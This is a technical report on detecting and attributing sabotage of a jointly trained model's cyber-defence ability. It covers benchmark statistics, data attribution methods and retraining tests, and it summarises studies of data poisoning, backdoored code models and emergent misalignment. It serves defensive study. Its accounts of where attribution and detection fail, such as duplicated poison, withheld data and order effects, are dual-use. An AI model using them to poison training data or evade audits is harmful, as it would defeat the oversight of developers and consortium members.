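A benchmark with 41 tasks, the size of ExploitBench, would therefore reliably detect only a loss of about eight tasks or more, even with the better method. It would detect a loss of 9.5 points, the size Moonshot reported, only about a quarter of the time. These figures are approximate because there are so few tasks, and ExploitBench's partial credit may make it somewhat more sensitive. UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3's overall hacking ability a wider margin of error than other models' because the estimate came from ExploitBench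 alone.

Asking each question several times also helps, because a model may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the smallest gap, δ, that a test will find 80% of the time:

δ = 2.8 √((ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of answers to each. The two σ² terms measure the randomness in each model's answers, and ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies from question to question. Collecting more answers per question shrinks only the σ² terms. With plausible values, increasing the answers per question from one to ten reduces the smallest detectable gap on a 198-question test from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even with no randomness in the answers, detecting a 3-point gap would take about 969 questions.

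The real margins of error are often wider, because test writers commonly ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test, which had 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

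Question-by-question comparison also requires a second model. A predicted score is a single number, so it can't be compared this way, and its full error adds to the uncertainty. If Zeng and Papailiopoulos's errors followed a bell curve, a median error of 4.6 points would mean that an auditor could detect a shortfall 80% of the time only if it reached about 19 points. With Hu and colleagues' more accurate forecasts, the shortfall would have to reach about 7 points.

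### Luck in the training run

Two models trained on identical data can still score differently. A random seed determines a model's starting parameters and often the order of its training data, so a different seed produces a slightly different model.

In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting parameters. The standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, 0.57 on MMLU, 1.11 on HumanEval and 2.15 on COPA, which has only 100 questions. Every run used the same data order, so these figures may understate the usual variation. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu reports accuracy swings of 2% to 4% in models with 1.3 billion parameters.

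Scores can vary even more between fine-tuning runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. The resulting models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 questions. Much of the drop in the second run was in logic, where the model scored 35.6%, compared with 56.2% and 54.0% in the other runs. An auditor who saw only the second run might have suspected targeted damage to the model's reasoning. But in that run the model also left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, so part of the loss may have been a formatting problem.

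The researchers estimated they would need about 11 runs of each version to detect a gap of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect a gap of 3.2. These estimates are very uncertain because they are based on only three runs.

Adding more questions cannot remove this kind of luck. Suppose a model's true ability in a field varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The smallest gap we could reliably detect by comparing two single runs on 500 questions would then rise from 5.7 points to about 7. Even with unlimited questions, it would be about 4 points. We could not tell whether a smaller gap came from the data or the seed.

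A consortium can estimate this variation from the last few saved versions of a single run, without repeating the full run. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with a billion parameters, changing either the starting parameters or the order of the data. Benchmarks that varied more between runs also varied more between the last few saved versions of a single run. Comparing these versions requires no extra training, but it would not reveal that chance had made the whole run unusually bad.

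Repeated small training runs can detect modest differences in data quality. *ReScraper* (2026) trained 400-million-parameter models on two differently cleaned web corpora, with five seeds for each corpus. The average benchmark scores were 15.4 and 14.2 on a 100-point scale, and every run on the better corpus beat every run on the other. Five runs per corpus were enough because the scores for each corpus varied by only about 0.4 points.

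However, small models do not always rank datasets as larger ones do. Heineman and colleagues compared 25 corpora in pairs, using models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The two sizes gave the same ranking for 89% of pairs on MMLU but only 68% on MBPP, where chance would give 50%.

### Which benchmarks separate signal from noise

A good benchmark gives clearly different scores to better and worse models, and similar scores to nearly identical ones. Heineman and colleagues define signal as the gap between the highest and lowest model scores, and noise as the standard deviation of scores across the last saved versions of a single run. They divide both by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise predicted how well small models ranked datasets, though neither measure did so alone.

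The way a test is scored can change this ratio greatly. Accuracy counts only whether an answer is right. Bits per byte measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, adjusted for its length, so it can show a decline before any answer changes from right to wrong. The table compares the two, with prediction error given as a percentage of the true value.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Prediction error, usual score | Prediction error, bits per byte |
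|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

Bits per byte improved prediction on 73% of the benchmarks but made it much worse on SQuAD. It measures only the probability the model assigns to a reference answer. Tian and Rizoiu's guessing game showed that such probabilities can be a poor guide to decisions, so a consortium should use both kinds of score.

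Heineman and colleagues found that a subset of 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test. Many of the least reliable subjects contained faulty questions. Dropping those subjects makes sense for comparing models in general, but an auditor looking for sabotage might discard the damaged subject this way, so correcting the questions would be safer.

### Checking hundreds of subfields

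An average can hide a severe loss in one subject. If a benchmark gives equal weight to 57 subjects, a 20-point drop in one of them lowers the average by 0.35 points, which is far too small to detect reliably even with MMLU's 14,042 questions.

Tian and Rizoiu found large differences of this kind when they compared a model trained on false capitals with one that had received only instruction tuning. The first model scored 0.46 points higher on MMLU overall, but 16 points lower on Global Facts and 15 points lower on abstract algebra. An auditor who looked only at the overall score would have missed both losses. The falsehoods may not have caused them, because the two models had received different kinds of training.

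Testing every subfield separately creates false alarms. Suppose a consortium divides its benchmarks into 200 subfields and tests each at the usual 5% level. If the model is undamaged, about ten subfields will still show a significant difference, and about five of those will look like losses. A member accused because of one such result could be innocent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 subfields, a result then counts only if chance would produce one as extreme in no more than 1 of 4,000 tests. This makes real losses harder to detect. With 50 questions per subfield, compared question by question, the smallest detectable loss rises from about 18 points to 29. The correction also matters for ordinary comparisons between models. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, re-analysed a public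 ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours were not significant after correction.

Testing in two rounds would use questions more efficiently. The consortium could use the first 50 questions to draw up a shortlist of, say, ten suspicious subfields, then test each with 500 new questions. After correcting for ten tests, the second round would reliably detect a loss of about 7.5 points. It needs new questions because the shortlisted subfields' first scores partly reflect bad luck. The shortlist would still miss many moderate losses, since a subfield with a real loss of 10 points would make the list only about a third of the time.

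Finding damage in the most important fields should not depend on a shortlist. If the members name five critical fields before training and prepare 500 questions for each, they can reliably detect losses of about 7 points.

### Designing a test for one field

A sensitive test of cyber defence would need roughly a thousand independent questions, or fewer if the model answers each several times. Ten questions about each of 50 intrusions might provide little more information than one question about each. The intrusions should also cover each branch of the field separately, because a test consisting mostly of office-network attacks would be a poor measure of how well a model defends power grids.

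A benchmark can show damage only if its questions suit the model's ability. In Madaan and colleagues' experiment, models scored about 26% on standard MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of knowledge could hardly have lowered the score. When the researchers removed the lettered options and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the text of each answer, the average score rose to 37% and improved steadily during training. Questions that every model answers correctly are equally uninformative.

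Long practical tasks are closer to real work than short questions, but they are expensive, so tests often contain fewer than 100 of them. Wang points out that a pass or fail gives very little information for a lot of work. Scoring each stage of an investigation separately would give more, and might show whether the model misread the logs or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The test itself also needs checking. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method with two checks. It compares two samples from the same model, where any difference is a false alarm, and it includes cases with a known effect to confirm that the test can detect it. For a joint project, a small model trained without cyber-defence text could serve as the known case. If the test cannot distinguish that model from a matched control, a clean result for the joint model is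 weak evidence that it is undamaged.

Auditors should vary the answer format as well. All 12 of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned models seemed to lose about 3 points on common-sense questions. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more restricted format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

A damaged model can show no statistically significant loss on a benchmark. If two models get identical scores on 500 questions, the usual 95% margin of error is still about 4 points either way. The members should agree beforehand on the largest loss they can accept and require the whole margin to fall within that limit.

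### Why members should not see the questions

A member that knew the test questions could contribute enough sound material for the model to answer them and withhold the rest of its archive. The model would then pass the test despite a serious gap. An honest member could also spoil the test by accident, for example by contributing a document that contained the answers.

Public benchmarks have this weakness, so an independent evaluator should keep the questions for critical fields secret and search the contributed data for copies. Members could know which subjects the test covers, since that would encourage them to supply good data on every subject. The evaluator should also replace questions regularly, because detailed results can reveal their content.

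An expert still has to write the questions, and the best experts may work for the member under suspicion. To address this, several members could submit questions privately, with each seeing only its own. The evaluator could then compare the model's scores across members' questions. An unusually high score on one member's questions might mean that the member tailored its data to them, or that its questions were easier. Testing other models on the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

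This arrangement fails when only one member knows the subject. If only one member understands its power grid's control systems, for example, the others cannot write reliable questions about them or say how well the model should perform.

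## Attribution experiments: tracing a drop in scores to training data

If testing shows that a joint model is worse at cyber defence than it should be, the members will want to know which documents caused the problem. Data attribution means estimating how much particular training data changed a particular output or score. The most direct way is to retrain the model without a document and measure the difference. No consortium could do that for millions of documents, so most methods estimate the effect from an existing model.

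In experiments, the best attribution methods find nearly all of a small set of planted errors in fine-tuning data. They often do much worse when many documents repeat the same error or when good documents resemble the bad ones. None of them can identify a document that a member never supplied.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on one text, called the query, would change if training had given slightly more weight to one document. The query might be an answer in which the model blamed an intrusion on the wrong cause.

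Engineers calculate a gradient for the query and another for the document. A gradient has one number per parameter, which gives how quickly the loss changes as that parameter changes. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that makes the document more likely also makes the query more likely. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, give the standard formula:

I(d, q) = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

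Here g_d and g_q are the gradients of the document and the query, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. The loss curves sharply in directions where many other documents constrain the parameters, and there H⁻¹ shrinks the document's influence. A single document can have a large effect in directions that few others constrain.

A positive score means extra weight on the document would make the query more likely. An auditor studying a wrong answer would therefore read the documents with the highest scores. The auditor could also use the correct answer as the query and look for documents with negative scores, which made that answer less likely.

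The exact calculation is impossible for a large model, because with a billion parameters H would have 10¹⁸ entries. Researchers instead approximate H from the gradients of the training documents. They also compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers, while roughly preserving how well any two gradients match.

### Adding up gradients from saved checkpoints

A simpler method, TracIn, leaves out H and uses several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe it as a weighted sum of gradient products over the course of training:

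TracIn(d, q) = η₁(g_q · g_d at checkpoint 1) + η₂(g_q · g_d at checkpoint 2) + …

Each η is the learning rate at that checkpoint, included because the same gradient moves the model further when the learning rate is higher. Summing over checkpoints can reveal influence that has faded by the end of training. But engineers have to save the checkpoints and calculate gradients at each one, so five checkpoints take about five times as much computation as one.

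### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared gain or loss among the players. A project member's value is the average change in the result when that member joins, taken over every possible order in which the members could join.

Suppose members A and B supply the same false reports, and either set alone is enough to lower a benchmark score by 5 points. Member C supplies sound data. Removing only A's data or only B's would leave the score just as low, so removing one member at a time would identify nobody as the cause. The Shapley value averages each member's effect over every order in which the members could join. A joins before B in half of those orders and causes the full 5-point drop, and in the other half it causes none. A's Shapley value is therefore a loss of 2.5 points, B's is the same, and C's is zero.

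This solves the problem of shared blame, but it requires a trained model for every combination of members. Three members have eight combinations, and the seven countries behind EFAI would have 128. Individual documents would have far too many combinations to train a model for each. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists even the approximate versions among the methods that need a lot of computation and are hard to scale.

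A cheaper approach calculates Shapley values during a single training run by treating each training step as a small game. If a step uses data from A, B and C, the loss on the query falls by approximately:

η(g_q · g_A + g_q · g_B + g_q · g_C)

Each member's value for that step is its own term, and the engineers add these terms over the whole run. At this level of approximation, the result is the same as TracIn's with a checkpoint at every step, and it also depends on the order of the data. If A's reports come first and the model learns a false claim from them, B's copies produce smaller gradients, so A gets most of the blame. More exact versions correct for how members' data interact within a step, but they cannot remove this effect of order.

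### From document scores to member scores

To compare members, an auditor has to combine the scores of each member's documents, and the method used can change who looks responsible. In this invented example, the query is a wrong diagnosis, and a positive score means that a document made the model more likely to give it.

| Member | Documents and scores | Total | Average of ten highest |
|---|---|---|---|
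| A | 10,000 at +0.001 | +10.0 | +0.001 |
| B | 990 at −0.010, and 10 at +0.800 | −1.9 | +0.800 |
| C | 1,000 at −0.005 | −5.0 | −0.005 |

Member A has the highest total score because it supplied ten times as many documents as the others, and each pushed the model very slightly towards the wrong answer. Member B supplied ten harmful documents, but its total is negative because its sound reports outweigh them. Ranking members by the average of their ten highest scores puts B first.

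Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for this problem and tested it on images, text and malware with ten kinds of attack. It gives each data owner a responsibility score based on the most relevant examples in that owner's data. The system stores compressed gradients from training, so it still works if an owner has since deleted its data or left the project. It relies on the assumption that sound examples rarely match a wrong answer as closely as poisoned ones do.

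Rose and colleagues also examined an earlier method that makes a model approximately forget one owner's data at a time and checks whether the error disappears. It worked well against a single attacker. But in an idealised test, even exact removal failed completely when two owners held copies of the same poison, as in the example of A and B.

UTrace starts from one misclassified input, but a consortium might know only that its model's score has dropped. Suppose a model should answer 70% of 500 questions correctly but gets only 65% right. Of its 175 wrong answers, about 150 would have been wrong anyway. The auditor does not know which 25 the bad data caused, so most of the answers they trace would be ordinary mistakes.

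### Finding planted false facts

In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether attribution could find false facts in fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on 100 examples that repeated one error and 900 ordinary instructions. The error replaced silver with sodium in one version and Canada with Korea in the other. The models repeated the error on 78% to 87% of test questions.

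Their method, RepT, uses a model's internal activity instead of its parameters. For each example, it records the activity at the end of the prompt and how that activity would have to change to produce the first token of the response. It then ranks the training examples by how closely their records match the record for the wrong answer. The table shows what share of the 100 highest-ranked examples were planted errors, with the range across the three models. Choosing examples at random would give 10%.

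| Method | Silver replaced by sodium | Canada replaced by Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 35–43% | 28–39% |
| TracIn | 37–46% | 34–44% |
| LoGra (compressed influence function) | 39–53% | 27–45% |
| RepT | 94–98% | 88–92% |

RepT also scaled to a model with 70 billion parameters. Harmful examples planted in the data made up 98.5% of the 100 training examples it ranked highest, and the run took about five hours. The standard influence function ran out of memory.

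The test was easier than a real investigation would be, because presumably few of the 900 ordinary instructions were about silver or Canada. A method that simply found every example on the subject would have done well, and the researchers did not compare RepT with a text search. In a joint model's training data, the false incident reports would be mixed in with thousands of accurate ones about similar intrusions.

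*DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), included a test with this difficulty. The researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. To make the task harder, they added safe examples that looked like the unsafe ones, such as polite refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the average precision of each method's ranking for an 8-billion-parameter model. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.01 or less.

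| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With similar-looking safe examples |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS (adjusted gradients) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Plain gradient product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard (a safety classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |

WildGuard classifies each text as safe or unsafe without using the damaged model. It was less accurate than the best similarity method in the easy test but far more accurate than any similarity method in the hard one. If anyone knows what a correct report would say, a consortium may therefore do better to have experts or a language model check the contributed reports directly.

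No method did best on every task in the benchmark. Jiao and colleagues tried to find the documents from which a model had learned certain altered facts. Ranking documents by gradient similarity put 63% of the right ones in the top 50, twice as many as a word search. Ranking them by similarity of internal activity did equally well.

### Tracing a loss of safety to harmless-looking examples

Some damaging examples contain nothing a reader would call harmful. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, October 2026) studied emergent misalignment in two models fine-tuned on insecure code. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs with the gradients of the models' harmful answers on other subjects.

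For a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, a randomly chosen insecure program scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. For a Qwen model, this happened 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Qwen result is far too weak to identify any single program as insecure. Averaging scores over thousands of documents could still show a clear difference between two members, but that difference might come from the subjects or coding styles of their documents.

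The researchers then ranked all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by how closely their gradients matched those of unsafe answers. With a simplified version of LoRIF and a small model, the ranking took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They removed the top 20%, trained new models on the rest, and measured how often an automated attack could make each model comply with harmful requests.

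| Model | All data | Worst 20% removed by an AI judge | Top 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The judge was a language model that rated the safety of each example's text. It helped little here because the damaging examples looked harmless, whereas the unsafe examples in *DATE-LM* were recognisable. The new models mostly kept their scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming.

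The gradient method also separated sources that the judge did not. The judge removed 15.4% to 15.6% of the examples from each of three mathematics collections, while the gradient method removed 7.9%, 17.2% and 19.4%. A consortium could compare its members' contributions in the same way. Reddy and colleagues offer possible explanations, such as failed attempts to run code, but stress that they have not established a cause. They also had over 43,000 examples of the behaviour they wanted to trace, whereas a lost skill may produce many different wrong answers with no common pattern.

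### Poison forensics and faulty code

Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced poison forensics in 2022. Their method, as Rose and colleagues describe it, sorts training examples into groups with similar gradients and makes the model approximately forget one group at a time. If the error remains, the investigators rule out that group. They repeat this until they can rule out no more groups.

In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this method and 15 others on models that complete code. Their data contained 80,000 ordinary Python files and 20 files with a planted security flaw, or 140 for one of the attacks. In the main comparison of eight attacks and three kinds of flaw, Shan's method missed between 17% and 89% of the bad files.

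The researchers' own system, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. A language model reads the faulty code and summarizes what makes it dangerous. A search program then selects the 500 training files most similar to the faulty code, and the language model decides which of them contain the same flaw. None of these steps uses gradients. Tracing one faulty completion cost $0.33 and took less than a minute. The system also worked with 8 million ordinary files.

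False alarms are a bigger problem than the reported rate suggests. In one case, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 ordinary files, a false-positive rate that rounds to zero. But there were only 20 bad files, so about two-thirds of the files it flagged were ordinary. A member could easily come under suspicion for code that was merely careless.

These attacks were backdoors. Gao and colleagues assumed clean pretraining and honest fault reports from users, and they excluded faults caused by imbalanced data. Their approach could still help with data that degrades a model's capabilities if the errors share a recognisable pattern, such as the same wrong diagnosis. It would be much less useful if the model had simply become worse at investigating.

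### The cost at the scale of a pretraining corpus

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the largest published attribution over a pretraining corpus. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and scored all 365 million passages with a method called TrackStar. It compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which engineers can store and reuse for any later query.

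At two bytes per number, that comes to about 48 terabytes. Calculating a gradient for every passage takes roughly as much computing power as training on the corpus once. The model had trained on it twice, so by this rough estimate attribution took about half as much computing power as training. The computing power needed grows in proportion to the size of both the model and the data. For the 10-trillion-token corpus in the running example, the gradients would fill about 3,000 terabytes. Indexing only the 100 billion tokens on cyber defence would take about 30 terabytes, but it would miss any harmful text filed under another subject.

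Searching fine-tuning data takes much less compute and storage than searching a full pretraining corpus. Li and colleagues applied LoRIF to a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The stored gradients took up about 1.4 terabytes, and scoring 1,000 queries took 14 minutes. They left full pretraining corpora to future work.

Even a complete search may not lead to a false document. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar was the best of the methods they tested at finding passages that influenced an answer, while a word search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many influential passages only made a particular kind of answer, or a common name, more likely, so an auditor might find that the main influences on a wrong diagnosis contain no error. The gap between influencing an answer and stating the fact narrowed in larger models and with more training.

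TrackStar did worse in a later comparison. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced sentences it had written back to the training data. One training step on the ten passages TrackStar ranked highest changed a sentence's probability by 8.9% on average, compared with 8.8% for ten random passages and 57.0% for ten found by a word search.

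Berdoz and colleagues' own method achieved 77.7%. It trains one copy of the model to make the sentence more likely and another to make it less likely, then finds the training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies. Because the method needs only the loss, it can score any amount of text, including a member's whole contribution. They used only 25 sentences in the test and left out a correction that TrackStar applies for specific tasks.

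A member without access to the joint model could try a proxy, a small model trained on the same data. Zhang and colleagues found that proxies gave useful attribution scores if they were from the same design family as the target model, even when their size differed, but proxies of an unrelated design failed. The method also requires the complete training data, which members might not be willing to share.

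### Why small scores can hide a large effect

Adding up document scores assumes that each document's effect doesn't depend on the others. This assumption fails badly when the pool mentions a fact only slightly more often than the model needs to learn it. Removing any one mention then changes nothing, so each document that mentions the fact scores about zero, and so does their total. But removing many of these documents together could prevent the model from learning the fact.

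Li and colleagues checked added-up scores against models retrained on parts of the data. The correlation was 0.34 for their best LoRIF setting and 0.39 for a far slower method, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of the gap comes from chance differences between training runs and errors in the individual scores, so the gap does not measure the effect of interactions alone. Such checks mostly use small models because retraining takes a lot of compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about 5,700 GPU-hours of retraining to validate its results, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) limited its main retraining tests to models of up to 160 million parameters.

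Individual training documents are harder to find when many of them state the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model 50 invented facts, each stated in between 1 and 50 differently worded documents. TRAK, a compressed approximation of the influence function, found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each had 50. The share found by EK-FAC, a more accurate approximation, fell from 70% to 45%.

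Part of the problem is that the usual loss function multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Once the model gives a false claim 99% probability, the words it learned the claim from keep only 1% of their signal, while the rest of the document adds noise. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the two changes raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

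The repair may work less well on a mixed corpus, because the tests had a clear set of right answers and used a model that had learned little else from the new data. A saboteur does more damage with consistent errors in many documents than with scattered ones, and without the repair, the consistent errors would also be the hardest to trace.

Attribution is also harder when training has several stages, because the influence formula assumes that the final parameters are the best fit to one body of data. Each stage of a joint model's training uses different data and sometimes has a different goal. In reinforcement learning, a grader rather than a document may cause an error. Chang and colleagues studied only pretraining, while Li and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues studied only fine-tuning. Saved checkpoints from every stage would help, but they would not settle cases where two stages together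 caused the damage. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiment, for example, true statements ruined a model's game play only if it had learned false ones first. Scores for the last stage could attribute that damage to the true statements.

### Low-quality, wrong and missing data

The methods differ in which of the three routes to a weaker model they could trace.

| Method | Low-quality data | Subtly wrong data | Skewed mixture |
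|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions and TracIn | Possibly, as an unusually small benefit | Specific errors in a few documents | No |
| Shapley values by member | Yes in principle, at high cost | Yes in principle, at high cost | Only as a small contribution |
| RepT | Untested | Specific errors, with strong results in small datasets | No |
| CodeTracer | No | Errors with a recognisable pattern | No |

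Filler is unlikely to push a model towards any particular wrong answer, so an auditor who starts from wrong answers would probably not find it. Using correct answers as queries might work better, though none of these experiments tried it. A member that supplied 40% of the text on cyber defence should have made many correct answers more likely. A total influence near zero would suggest that its text was useless, though it could also mean that other members had supplied the same material.

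None of the methods in the table can trace a drop in scores to withheld data, because a document outside the training set has no gradient, internal activity or text to compare. A low Shapley value can show that a member added little to the model's knowledge of a subject, but not whether the member withheld data or had nothing to add.

Removing the important facts from a document has much the same effect as withholding it. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and on variants of them. Some variants kept the subject and style but deleted or changed the facts needed to answer a question. The researchers counted these variants as wrong sources for a response and trained their method to rank them low. The method placed a true source in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best ordinary search. If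 a member submitted incident reports without their crucial details, a method that worked perfectly would rank them low.

The method would still rank other documents first. For example, Rathi and Radford's filtered model gave a false answer about colds. Tracing that answer might lead to accurate text about the weather, and to a contributor that had done nothing wrong.

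## Removal tests and records: confirming which contribution was responsible

Influence scores can point to an innocent member's documents, so the partners need a stronger test before they blame anyone. The most direct test is to retrain a model with sound documents in place of the suspect ones and see whether the lost ability returns. If it does, the suspect documents probably caused the loss. Determining whether the member that supplied them meant harm requires a different kind of evidence.

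### Finding when the score fell

Suppose seven members train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The engineers expected it to answer 70% of 1,000 private questions on cyber defence, but it answers 62%. Influence scores point to incident reports from member A. (All the figures for this investigation are invented.)

The engineers saved a checkpoint after every 250 billion tokens, so they have 40 to test. The score rises to 66% at 6 trillion tokens, drops to 60% by 6.5 trillion, and recovers only slightly by the end. Scores in programming and science rise throughout. The damage probably happened between 6 and 6.5 trillion tokens.

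Models can lose abilities during training without any sabotage. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes a public model with 70 million parameters that partly lost the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in a text, with one measure of this ability falling from 0.93 to 0.36 late in training. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studied even smaller models, found that further training on a different data mixture can undo rules a model has learned. The loss curve showed no sign of this, so engineers have to test abilities directly.

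Comparing an intermediate checkpoint with a finished model can also mislead. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained fully on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a 160-billion-token run, and the checkpoints consistently did worse. An engineer who compared the joint model's checkpoint at 6 trillion tokens with a finished model could therefore see worse performance that the contributed data did not cause.

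If the bad data was present from the first batch, the score may only rise more slowly than it should, and the checkpoints would not show when the damage began.

### Looking up what the model was reading

The engineers next look up the data the model processed between 6 and 6.5 trillion tokens. *TokenSmith* (2025) describes a tool that retrieves the exact batches used at any training step. They find two changes. Member A normally supplies 40% of the cyber-defence text, but in this stretch it supplied 80%. The engineers had also increased the share of general programming code.

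Developers already use such records to explain loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in training loss. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) inspected the batches that caused spikes, found sequences of words repeated over and over, and filtered them out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traced two early spikes to similar text, including sequences that consisted of a single repeated token. It also traced a series of small, regularly spaced dips in loss to the team's own sorting step, which had put duplicate documents at the same position in each of 16 blocks of data. A consortium that found a similar cause in its own data processing could clear its members of suspicion.

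Records do not always identify the contribution responsible. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that its team suspected bad data but could not trace the spikes to any particular training item. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), spikes typically come from an interaction between the data and the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters. When a spike occurred, that paper's team skipped the update and reused the same data in later batches. This improved training, which suggests that much of the data was harmless in itself.

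A companion model can help show whether the data or a fault in one training run caused the damage. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family in which the models with 3.7 billion and 36 billion parameters processed the same batches at every step. If a consortium trained two models this way and both got worse at cyber defence at the same point, the data would be the more likely cause.

For each document, the record should show which member supplied it, which other members supplied copies, how it was cleaned, and when the model trained on it. Timing matters because a document's effect depends on the stage of training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined 18 versions of the Pythia models and found that literature had more influence early in training, while science and technical text gained influence later. Forethought's *ML research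 directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) proposes tamper-proof records of all training data, and its author suspects that frontier companies do not yet keep them.

### Retraining with replacements

The investigation now has two possible causes, member A's reports and the extra code. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for testing such hypotheses. The researchers restart training from a saved checkpoint, replacing the documents they suspect of causing a behaviour and keeping everything else in the same order. They then compare the result with a model retrained on the original data.

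One experiment used exam questions that two OLMo 2 models had just learned to answer. It replaced the documents most relevant to those questions, which made up between 3.5% and 21.3% of the data in that stretch of training. Two search methods found these documents, one by matching keywords and the other by comparing meanings. The table gives accuracy on those questions, averaged over three runs. Always choosing the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

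| Benchmark | Model size | Original data | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 7 billion | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| SciQ (science) | 7 billion | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

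The documents clearly contributed to what the models learned, but the models still answered many questions correctly without them. In a separate test on simple facts, such as capital cities, Nadkarni and colleagues checked questions they had not targeted. Accuracy on those questions barely changed, so the replacement had not simply made the model worse overall. A consortium should include a similar check on other fields.

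Even identical reruns gave different results because of small variations in how the processors divide the work, so each version needs several runs. For the joint model, repeating 500 billion tokens of training would take 5% of the compute used for the original training. Five runs with the original data and five with replacements would take half of that original compute.

Proxy models are far cheaper. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens needs about 0.01% of the joint model's computing power. The engineers could train three versions:

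- one on a small sample of the original data
- one with sound incident reports in place of member A's
- one with the share of code restored to its earlier level

With five random seeds for each, the 15 models would cost about 0.15% of the original training.

The replacement reports need to match member A's in subject, length and style. If the engineers only deleted A's reports, the model would train on less cyber-defence text, and its score might fall even if those reports were faulty. Good replacements may be impossible to find when A is the only member that knows the subject.

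Suppose the score rises by 6 points when the engineers replace A's reports, and by less than 1 when they restore the share of code. They should then repeat the comparison with new seeds and new questions, because the first result may be partly due to luck. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, comparing one run of each version would reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. Five runs of each version would lower that threshold to about 3.5 points, and ten runs to about 2.5.

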